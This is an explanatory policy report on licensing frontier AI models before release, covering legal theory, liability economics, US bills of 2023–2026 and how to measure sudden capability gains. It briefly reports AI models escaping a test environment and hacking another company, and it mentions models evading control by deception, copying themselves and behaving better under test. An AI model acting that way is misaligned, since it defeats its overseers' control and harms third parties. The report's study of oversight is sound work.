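# Licensing frontier AI models before release: its value under gradual and sudden capability gains

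## What a licence is and how it differs from other oversight

Pre-deployment licensing legally bars a company from releasing a powerful AI model until a public authority has approved it. Governments have long controlled medicines, aircraft, banks and power stations in this way. The idea entered American AI policy in 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licensing in Senate testimony and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put forward a framework that included a licensing body. Political support has weakened since. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills and international rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding American proposals failed, while laws that mainly require developers to write and publish a safety plan passed. A federal executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme for government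 access to models before release.

### Three features of a licence

In *The Permit Power Revisited*, Biber and Ruhl (2016) define a permit as an agency's discretionary grant of permission to do what a statute would otherwise prohibit. Three features matter for AI. Release is prohibited by default, so a developer may not release a model if the authority has not responded. The authority has discretion to grant or refuse permission. It can also attach conditions to permission or revoke it later.

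What a law calls a form of oversight doesn't reliably show whether it is a licence. In the US Administrative Procedure Act, "license" covers certificates, approvals, registrations, charters and any other form of permission. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that American pesticide "registration" is a licence in substance, because the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a product's costs and benefits before approving it. Conversely, some schemes called permits allow an activity by default. Under the "general permits" that Biber and Ruhl describe, an agency approves a whole category of activity in advance, and anyone may proceed unless the agency withdraws the approval.

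### One release under eight rules

Suppose a company, Northfield, has finished training a model, N-4, and wants to offer it to the public on 1 March. The rule in force determines what Northfield has to do first.

| Rule | What Northfield must do before 1 March | What can stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Apply, hand over evidence, wait for a decision | Refusal, or simply no answer; revocation afterwards |
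| Registration | File the model's details with the government | A missing or false filing |
| Notification | Tell the authority about the planned release | An objection before the date |
| Voluntary testing | Nothing; it may let a government institute test N-4 | Northfield's own decision |
| Mandatory third-party audit | Let an independent evaluator examine N-4 | A missing audit; a bad one only if the law attaches a consequence |
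| Private certification | Nothing; it may seek a seal from an industry body | Northfield's own decision, or customers who insist on the seal |
| Liability after harm | Nothing | Fear of damages, which a court awards only later |
| Emergency stop order | Nothing | An order, once the authority has grounds to act |

Under both notification and licensing, the authority hears about N-4 in advance and can object. The two differ when the authority has not made a decision, for example because it is short of staff or the test results are ambiguous. The developer can then release N-4 on 1 March under notification but must wait under licensing. Licensing therefore places the burden of an undecided case on the developer, as a delay, instead of on the public, as a risk. This is its main advantage if N-4 is dangerous and its main drawback if N-4 is harmless.

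Most proposals for an AI register would ban the use of unregistered models, so a model would have to be registered before release, but no official would have to approve what the file contains. Guha and colleagues compare registration to ticking a box.

Several of the lighter rules already exist in the United States. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, tests models before release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Illinois has approved a law that makes third-party evaluation compulsory, whereas California only asks developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Stop orders have made less progress. S.B. 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it, and CSIS found no such duty in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan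 or New York. Even with a stop order, if Northfield has published N-4 for anyone to download, an order to Northfield does not reach the copies.

Real systems mix these rules. Every American maker of medical devices has to register, but the riskiest devices also need approval before sale.

### Licensing the model or the developer

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with contributors from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, notes that an AI licence could cover either an activity or an entity. Drug approval is an example of the first approach, because each new drug needs its own approval, however good its manufacturer's record. Bank licensing is an example of the second, because a bank needs a licence to operate but doesn't need the regulator's approval for each loan.

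Under a model licence, Northfield has to produce test results for N-4 and separate results for its successor, N-5. Policy writers call this approval regulation. Under a developer licence, the authority examines Northfield's security, risk assessment procedures and incident record. Northfield may then release N-4 and N-5 for as long as it keeps to the terms. A 2023 bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed a developer licence. It would have required companies running generative AI platforms above a certain size to hold a licence to operate, and their top executives to certify compliance every year.

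The weakness of a developer licence is that a careful company can still build a model that surprises it. A model licence requires a new review for each release, but someone must then define what counts as a new model. Developers update their systems often, and Guha and colleagues point out that an update can change a model's behaviour and its potential for misuse. If the definition is loose, a much stronger system can be released under an old approval, but if it is strict, officials must review every bug fix. A developer licence that includes a duty to test each model falls between the two kinds of licence.

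### Which models need a licence, and what a test looks for

Licensing proposals mostly aim at frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability existing at the time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses a relative definition like this. The 2023 white paper instead defines frontier models by danger, as highly capable foundation models (models that learn from very broad data and that users can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Over time, the two definitions can cover different models, because a model that competitors have passed is no longer a frontier model in the relative sense but is still as dangerous as before.

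Neither wording is precise enough for a statute, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge about theirs. Legislators have therefore turned to a compute threshold, which is the total number of arithmetic operations in training above which a rule applies. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require safety plans rather than licences, start at 10^26 operations and cover only developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on models trained with 10^25 operations or more.

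A developer can estimate this number before training begins, which makes it a convenient basis for a threshold, though a rough one. Better algorithms let smaller models match what larger ones could do earlier, so Guha and colleagues expect regulators to have to lower the threshold repeatedly. Outsiders also struggle to check the number. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 operations: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Anthropic's Mythos was not among them, though a month earlier its skill at finding software flaws had pushed the White House to consider mandatory review. Either Mythos used less computation or nobody outside the company could tell how much it had used. The European law addresses such cases by letting its AI Office designate a model that falls below the threshold.

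The amount of computation used to train a model does not directly measure what it can do, so an authority needs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. The standard examples are helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out destructive cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception. The cyber example is no longer hypothetical, since Mythos found thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own.

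A result like this means little without a comparison. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots for help in causing a pandemic, and got the names of four candidate pathogens and advice on obtaining them. Guha and colleagues then found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. Today's models are far stronger than those of 2023, but an evaluator still has to ask what a model provides that a search engine doesn't. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, proposed making a licence conditional on verified evaluations during training, before release and afterwards, but admitted that the science of evaluation was "very much in its infancy".

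### Control before the act and control after it

A licence requires a company to get official approval before it acts. Under liability, a victim can sue after being harmed and a court can award damages. The prospect of paying those damages gives the company a reason to be careful beforehand, and if that reason is strong enough, official approval is unnecessary.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) sets out when liability is too weak. The case for control before the act is stronger when the harm could exceed what the injurer can pay, when victims may never sue, and when the authority knows more about the risk than the private party does. Administrative cost also matters, and it tends to favour liability because courts act only after harm has occurred.

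Shavell put the argument into algebra in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A firm spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. Society does best if the firm minimises

x + p(x) · h

But the firm pays only if someone sues, which happens with probability q, and it cannot pay more than its assets, y. Left to liability alone, it minimises

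x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

If an accident would cause $100 billion of harm, and the firm has $20 billion in assets and an even chance of being sued, the firm will behave as if an accident cost $10 billion. Suppose the chance of an accident is p(x) = 1/(1 + x), an invented curve in which x is spending on care in billions of dollars. The right amount to spend is then $9 billion, which lowers the chance of an accident to 10%. The firm spends about $2.2 billion, which leaves the chance at 32%.

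In this model, the regulator cannot see how much harm each firm might do, so it sets one standard for all of them, based on the average. That standard is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the most dangerous. Regulation works better than liability if lawsuits are unlikely enough, firms' assets are small enough, or the firms are similar. If the threat of lawsuits still has some effect, it is usually best to use both, because liability pushes the riskier firms to do more than the standard requires.

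Writers on frontier AI cite these conditions chiefly because the possible harm is so large. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills one million people. Damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance, and after a worse catastrophe there might be no working court, or nobody left to sue. Victims of smaller harms may also not sue. Shavell's examples are injuries that are hard to trace to a source or that are spread thinly over many people. AI-assisted fraud and hacking would often be hard to trace, because a victim rarely learns which model the attacker used.

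A licence requires a knowledgeable regulator, which is a difficulty for its supporters. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers are best placed to improve safety practices. They also assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, so developers know the most about safety but have less reason than regulators to act on it.

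Legal scholars disagree about how much to rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, writing in Lawfare, give it a useful but subsidiary role and would probably choose regulation if they had to pick one. Gabriel Weil replied that liability directly addresses the core problem, which is that developers create risks that other people bear. Liability could also be strengthened without a licence. A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what any one of them can pay, modelled on the American state associations that pay claims when an insurer fails. In Shavell's terms, this raises y, the assets available to pay for harm. It would help when the damage exceeds one company's assets, but not when it exceeds those of the whole industry.

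Some preventive control is hard to avoid for harms on that scale. It need not be a licence, because a regulator can also set binding safety rules, inspect companies, and fine those that break the rules even if no one has been harmed yet. Anderljung and colleagues themselves would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate.

The value of a licence therefore depends largely on how well anyone can foresee what the next model will do. In the basic version of Shavell's model, each firm knows the harm it could cause. In an extension, firms may underestimate that harm, and liability then works even less well. If AI models improve in small steps, experience with one release helps predict the effects of the next, and a licence may add little to monitoring for problems and fixing them. If capability jumps, the first release could do irreversible damage,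 which is a reason to require permission beforehand. But officials may miss the jump as easily as the developer did, and it may happen inside the company long before anyone applies for a licence. More sudden gains could therefore either strengthen or weaken the case for licensing.

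## The licensing proposals and what each would require

Any proposal to license AI models has to settle which models need permission, when they need it, what the developer must show, who decides, and what happens if the authority does not answer. American proposals since 2023 differ on all five points, and several do not specify the last.

American drug law shows why that last point matters. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required drug makers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new product. As Salvador recounts in *Certified Safe* (2024), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only 60 days to reject an application. If it did not act in that time, the drug could go on sale, so the law in effect required companies to notify the agency and allowed the agency to object. In 1962, after the thalidomide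 disaster, Congress extended the period to 180 days, required clinical trials of effectiveness, and barred sales until the FDA approved the drug.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

In September 2023 the Office of Senator Blumenthal published the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, a one-page outline by Blumenthal and Hawley. It calls for an independent oversight body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models ("e.g., GPT-4") and companies whose models are used in high-risk situations such as facial recognition.

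GPT-4 was a clear enough example in 2023, when it was among the strongest models on the market, but many models that anyone can download now outperform it. A statute with GPT-4's capabilities as a fixed threshold would cover far more developers today than the senators could have intended. If the threshold instead moved with the best models available at the time, the statute would cover only a handful of developers.

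To hold a licence, a company would have to register information about its models and maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance, and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants and would run a public database of models and failures. The body's staff would be subject to conflict-of-interest rules.

These conditions concern the company more than the model, so the framework is closer to a developer licence than to approval regulation. Northfield, the invented company from the earlier example, would need a testing programme, but its model N-4 would not have to reach any particular score. The framework also sets no deadline for the oversight body and leaves open whether Northfield could release N-4 while the body was still deciding. Even the basic duty is unclear, because the senators say companies would have to "register" but also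 refer to "licensing requirements". A one-page outline can leave these details to whoever drafts the bill, but they determine how strict the scheme would be.

Besides licensing, the senators wanted victims to be able to sue AI companies, and wanted Congress to make clear that Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post, does not protect AI. In Shavell's model, this combination of control beforehand and liability afterwards is usually preferable.

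### A duty to be tested, without a pass mark

On 29 September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that replaces the earlier reference to GPT-4. The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to set up an evaluation programme. Every developer of a covered system would have to take part and hand over what the Secretary asked for, which could include source code, training data and the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model behaves). A developer that did not comply could not release its system and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation.

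The programme would offer classified tests, including attempts by expert teams to break through a model's safeguards, and give the developer a formal report on the risks. But S. 2938 does not make release depend on the contents of that report. Suppose Northfield takes part, supplies the weights of N-4, and gets a report that N-4 can help an amateur attack the power grid. Northfield may still release N-4 on 1 March. It may also release N-4 before the department has finished testing, provided Northfield has supplied everything the Secretary requested.

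The bill is therefore a weaker control on release than the framework. The framework also sets no standard for passing, but it lets an official body grant or withhold a licence, and that body could turn Northfield down if Northfield's risk management looked inadequate. S. 2938 gives officials nothing to refuse. However, the bill is much stronger on access to information, since the framework doesn't mention access to weights or code.

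The senators designed the programme to gather evidence on which Congress could base later rules. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing, and then update it every year. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, up to and including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

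Gathering information before requiring licenses makes sense if next year's models resemble this year's. If a model with dangerous new capabilities appeared during the first year, the government would know more about it than it would today, but the Act would give it no power to stop a cooperative developer from releasing the model.

Two definitions in the bill could cause trouble later. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which every current model sometimes does. That is harmless in a research programme, but a licensing authority that rejected models for meeting this definition would have to refuse every current model. The definition of a covered system relies on a computation threshold. The Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution of Congress approving it became law. Until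 then, a model that reached dangerous abilities with less computation would stay outside the programme.

S. 2938 keeps the framework's licensing body only as a subject for the Secretary's recommendations. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The main measures of 2026 have other origins. One House bill came out of a broader House package, and three other senators have led the Senate's negotiations.

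### Proposals for an agency with a veto

In May 2023 Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also asked for safety standards, including tests for particular dangers such as a model's ability to copy itself onto other machines, and for audits by independent experts. A month earlier Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, had told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that the country needed a licensing regime. He wanted it to cover computing power as well as trained models, and to require guarantees of security before the most capable models were used. Neither man addressed deadlines or what would happen if the authority failed to answer.

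The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues that summer described in more detail what a licence holder might have to do. A developer would assess each model for dangerous capabilities and for how well people can control it, bring in outside experts, and choose the form of release according to the risk. The outcome could fall between approval and refusal, such as release with extra training that makes the model more likely to decline risky requests. The developer would repeat the assessment if new information emerged after release. The paper presents licensing as one way to enforce these standards, and a supervisory authority that identifies and punishes violations as another.

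For the most capable models, the paper also suggests "avoiding large jumps in capabilities between model generations", a standard that bears directly on sudden gains. A licence with this condition would restrain developers from making such a jump, as well as screening models after one. Anderljung and colleagues call practices of this kind nascent. To comply, a developer would have to predict the size of the next step, or be willing to stop training or hold back a model that turned out too capable.

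The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill in 2024 that would require developers of the most capable systems to get permits from a new federal agency. S. 5616, a Senate bill in the previous U.S. Congress, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, computer chips and cloud computing.

Salvador's scheme is the most complete of these. He took it mainly from the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies a new type of aircraft, where the regulator is involved from the design stage. It applies to any model whose planned training exceeds a large compute threshold, and it has four stages:

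1. Before training, Northfield applies for a training authorisation. It describes the model, gives a timetable and an estimate of how capabilities will progress, and lets the regulator verify its safety and security measures.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists the requirements that the model has to meet before release. Northfield plans an experiment for each.
3. After training, Northfield runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list.
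4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a "deployment card", which sets out the conditions of lawful release and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

If the regulator makes no decision at either gate, Northfield may not proceed with training or release. The scheme also covers a sudden capability gain inside the company. If N-5 turns out far stronger halfway through training than Northfield's filed forecast predicted, the monitoring should show the difference. The regulator will still be writing the list of requirements and can add one for the unexpected ability.

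All this depends on tests and standards that did not exist when Salvador wrote. He names five obstacles: developers might use a model without permission, for example internally; nobody has a full list of what makes a model ready for release; the experiments to prove each item may be unreliable; a compute threshold may fail to separate dangerous models from safe ones; and the paperwork could slow American companies down. His most urgent recommendations, which prepare for licensing more than they carry it out, are to improve evaluations, begin specifying what readiness for release means, and track computing power better.

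### Why drug-style approval fits AI badly

Salvador started from aircraft, but many advocates of licensing have pointed to the FDA. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines that comparison. Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has also written a history of the agency.

In their account, drug approval works because it combines compulsory testing with a veto, and each strengthens the other. The regulator's standard for allowing a drug to be sold is higher than the company's own, so the company tests more than it otherwise would. The company also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust, because it will need approval for its next drug. Most of the cost comes from the trials rather than the decision. A mere barrier to entry, such as a fee or a form, has none of these effects.

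The system also needs a well-defined product. The thousands of patients who take a drug all take the same molecule, so a regulator can pool their experiences. AI models keep changing after release. Developers update them, and customers, who usually know less about a model than its developer does, may train it further on new data or connect it to software that lets it act on its own. A regulator may then learn little about one version from evidence about another.

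Deep uncertainty is a different obstacle. Drug regulators mostly know which dangers to look for. Liver damage, for example, is a common danger with established ways to measure it and estimate its probability. For AI, it may be impossible to estimate the probabilities of the possible harms, or even to list them. Expert teams that test a model by attacking it tend to look for dangers that people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in a test than in use.

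This objection is strongest when capabilities jump, because past experience is then least useful for deciding what to test for. But it applies to every system that relies on testing, whether voluntary or compulsory, and a licensing requirement at least keeps the model off the market in the meantime. Carpenter and Ezell warn, however, that being able to imagine a horrific outcome does not by itself justify the most restrictive response.

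Carpenter and Ezell also point to transmissible risks, which spread beyond the user. Most side effects of a drug harm only the patient, and a clinical trial exposes a limited number of volunteers, but a model that helped someone build a pathogen would harm people who had never used it. A model may also be dangerous before release because thieves could copy its weights, whereas a failed drug left on a shelf poses little danger. They therefore ask whether approval should begin before a large training run.

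Licensing also depends on how much officials can see. The FDA follows clinical trials on roughly the same schedule as the company that runs them, whereas AI developers share little about their internal tests. Even the FDA has trouble once a drug is on sale. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out follow-up studies. Close oversight can also require a large staff. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

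Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of an approval system for AI models. Training a frontier model uses so much computing power that data-centre operators may notice it even if the developer doesn't disclose it, and a few large developers are easier to watch than hundreds of small ones. They expect better evaluations and lessons from other kinds of AI regulation to remove some of the obstacles. On their argument, a veto tied to testing is still worth having, but the government has to build the conditions for it first. S. 2938 follows much the same order and has the same weakness, since the veto may arrive after a sudden gain in capabilities.

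### Congress in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. One of the models had not yet been released, as Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A release licence would not have applied, because OpenAI was evaluating the models internally. On 23 July, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. By September senators were negotiating their own bill, and in November three House members published an outline of a SAFE AI Act.

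None of the three House measures would make a developer wait for an official to approve a model. The Senate bill might, depending on terms the negotiators had not settled.

| Proposal | Models covered | When permission is needed | What the developer must show | Who decides | If the authority does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | General-purpose models such as GPT-4; high-risk uses | Not specified | Programmes for risk, testing, data and incidents | Independent body | Not specified |
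| Stage-by-stage approval, 2024 | Above a large compute threshold | Before training and before release | Results that meet each requirement | Federal regulator | Training or release waits |
| S. 2938, 2025 | Above 10^26 operations | No approval, but no release without taking part | Whatever materials the Secretary requests | Nobody approves | Release goes ahead |
| Senate negotiations, 2026 | The most advanced models | Not settled | Design aimed at preventing catastrophe | Federal government; courts can review | Not settled |
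| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Above 10^26 operations; more duties for larger companies | Never, but large developers must file a statement first | Company details; a public risk report by the day of release | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Release goes ahead |
| SAFE AI Act outline, 2026 | Frontier AI | No licence announced | A safety framework | Government, in an emergency | Release goes ahead |
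| AI Kill Switch Act, 2026 | For a federal agency to define | Never | The ability to shut the model down | Department of Homeland Security, in an emergency | Release goes ahead |

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed of the new measures. This description follows the July text, which Representative Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, revised in November. The Act registers large developers rather than licensing them, and it requires even less than a register of models would. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and no official has to approve it. A company that operates without one pays $10,000 a day.

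The only licences in the bill are for auditors. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation, which needs a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The auditor reports at least every six months on whether the developer keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. The developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the auditor then gives an opinion on whether the response is adequate. The bill fines a developer for refusing access or filing no response, but not for a bad assessment alone. The auditor, however, can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to be unsafe and it had not raised the problem.

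The bill allows for a jump in capabilities within the six months by requiring a supplementary report within seven days when an auditor determines that new capabilities have invalidated its earlier findings. If the auditor sees an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The bill also covers internal use and requires large developers to send the government summaries of the resulting risks, normally every three months.

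The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model. This power covers more than S. 2938, which bars only release outside the developer. An applicant for a licence has to show that its model is safe enough, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary has to find that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Secretary can issue provisional orders on a preliminary basis, but somebody must still have noticed the danger first. If nobody has, Northfield can release N-4 without waiting.

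The bill's coverage has two gaps. First, a company counts as "large" only if it has both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing would therefore escape the audits and quarterly summaries, however strong its internal models, though not incident reports or emergency orders. Second, the Under Secretary may raise the compute threshold but not lower it, although Guha and colleagues expect such thresholds to need lowering. The Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the Under Secretary's rule-making authority as "narrow", so the new office would have little room to correct such gaps by regulation.

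The AI Kill Switch Act, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, is narrower. It would require companies to have a way to shut down their most powerful models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it in emergencies such as a loss of control. Roll Call reports maximum fines of $2 million a day for a company without a working switch and $20 million a day for one that ignores an order. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which models and incidents the law covers. A shutdown order would help only with models that the company still controls.

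The Senate negotiations could produce something closer to a licence. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays Reuters reporting, developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators are the Republican majority leader, John Thune; the Commerce Committee's chairman, Ted Cruz; and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

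Whether this amounts to a licence depends on whether developers must wait for government testers to finish or may release a model unless the government objects in time, as under the drug law of 1938. That question was still under discussion. Much of the dispute over how strong the bill would be is therefore about who runs the tests. Klobuchar has insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test models.

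The SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), it would require safety frameworks and incident reports, introduce outside checks, and provide civil penalties. The government would have emergency authority to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stricter rules, whereas the Senate draft would override state AI laws. Maloy wants companies to "show they've done their homework" before wide use, but the announcement mentions no official who would have to approve their safety work before release.

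Even the groups pressing for stronger laws have not made licensing their minimum demand. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. They also wanted more scrutiny of models before both internal and external deployment, but did not ask the government to require a permit for release.

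No federal licence for frontier models was in force in early December 2026, and the pre-release scheme under Executive Order 14409 remained voluntary. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces the FRONTIER Act, which had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, to the broader Great American AI Act. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that month that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, had expected a Senate bill as early as mid-September, but the negotiators had published no text by 14 September. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act were still seeking comments on their text in late November. Any bill that has not become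 law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

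## What counts as a gradual or a sudden capability gain

A capability gain is gradual if a model improves on its predecessor by about as much as the earlier trend predicts, even if that trend is very steep. It is discontinuous, or a jump, if the improvement is far larger than the trend predicts. People who worry about sudden AI progress usually speak of a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes quickly from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. That term doesn't specify whether the gains are gradual or come in jumps, which a regulator needs to know when judging the next model.

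### Four patterns behind "fast takeoff"

Suppose Northfield finishes a new model every six months and testers score each one for ability. People might call progress sudden if the scores followed any of these histories.

| Pattern | Results for successive models | What a regulator would observe |
|---|---|---|
| Steep but smooth growth | 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 | Every model scores about what the trend predicts, but tests and rules go out of date quickly |
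| Jump between two models | 1, 2, 4, 40, 80 | Nothing unusual until a model scores 40 where the trend predicted 8 |
| Smooth ability, sudden effect | Single steps done correctly: 84%, 92%, 96%, 98%, 99%. Whole attacks completed: 0%, 0%, 2%, 13%, 37% | Ordinary progress on tests of single steps, then attacks that start to succeed |
| Growth hidden inside the developer | All models: 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. Released models: 1, 2, 32 | A sixteenfold leap from one public model to the next |

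With steep growth, the last model adds more to the score than all the earlier ones together, which would surprise anyone who expected equal steps. Still, the first three scores are enough to predict the fourth. A jump can't be predicted this way, because before the model that scores 40, Northfield's record looks like that of any company whose models double in ability every six months.

The attack figures are for an attack with 100 steps in which one mistake ends the attempt. The model's error rate falls smoothly, halving each time. But a model that gets 96% of steps right completes the whole attack about once in 60 attempts, and one that gets 99% right completes it more than once in three attempts. A regulator would have to test whole attacks to anticipate this change.

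When growth is hidden, whether a gain looks sudden depends on who can see the company's internal results. An official who could read them would see four ordinary doublings between the scores of 2 and 32, while the public and an official who looks only at released models would see a single jump.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of technological trends that its researchers last substantially updated in 2020, measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress arrived at once:

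size of jump = (new level − old level) ÷ yearly progress − years elapsed

In the study's example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. A new design now takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

Large jumps are rare. The researchers chose 38 trends that looked likely to contain jumps, and found a clear jump of at least a century's progress in 12 of them. In the best-known case, nuclear weapons brought a jump of about 7,000 years' progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. They brought no clear jump in the cost of explosive energy, so whether an invention counts as a jump can depend on what people measure. The study included two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and results in the image-recognition contest that AlexNet won in 2012,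 and neither contained a jump of more than ten years.

Ten years is too coarse a standard for today's AI, where a jump of one year could overturn a regulator's plans. Many AI measures also grow by doubling, so the formula needs a small change:

size of jump = log₂(new level ÷ old level) × doubling time − time elapsed

The best-known such measure is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers record how long human experts take over a range of software tasks, then fit a curve that predicts how often a model succeeds at tasks of each length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works on them, since models usually finish several times faster than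 people do.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, described a possible jump. She reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released 2.5 months later, had one of about 12 hours, an increase of 1.26 doublings. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates that horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, so the gain was equal to 8.7 months of earlier progress. Since only 2.5 months had passed, Opus 4.6 was about six months ahead of that trend.

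That result depends on the trend used and on an imprecise measurement. In 2025 the doubling time was closer to 135 days, and on that trend the model was only three months early. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so on the 210-day trend the model could have been anywhere from two months late to almost two years early.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. An apparent jump in capability may just mean that a model has reached an easy stretch of the scale.

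### The takeoff debate

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. The speed depends on how much effort goes into improving the system, divided by how hard the system is to improve. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use only two classes, fast takeoffs that last days, weeks or months and slow ones that last years or decades. A six-month takeoff would be moderate for Bostrom and fast for them.

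Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about advanced AI, made the main case for very abrupt progress in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He argued partly from evolution. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and evolved from similar ones in a short time, yet humans can do vastly more. A modest improvement in a mind may therefore greatly increase what it can achieve. An AI could also use its abilities to improve itself, which no animal could do to its brain. Yudkowsky has compared this to a uranium pile, in which the reaction dies out while each fission sets off fewer than one more on average but grows rapidly once that number passes one, even though the pile has hardly changed.

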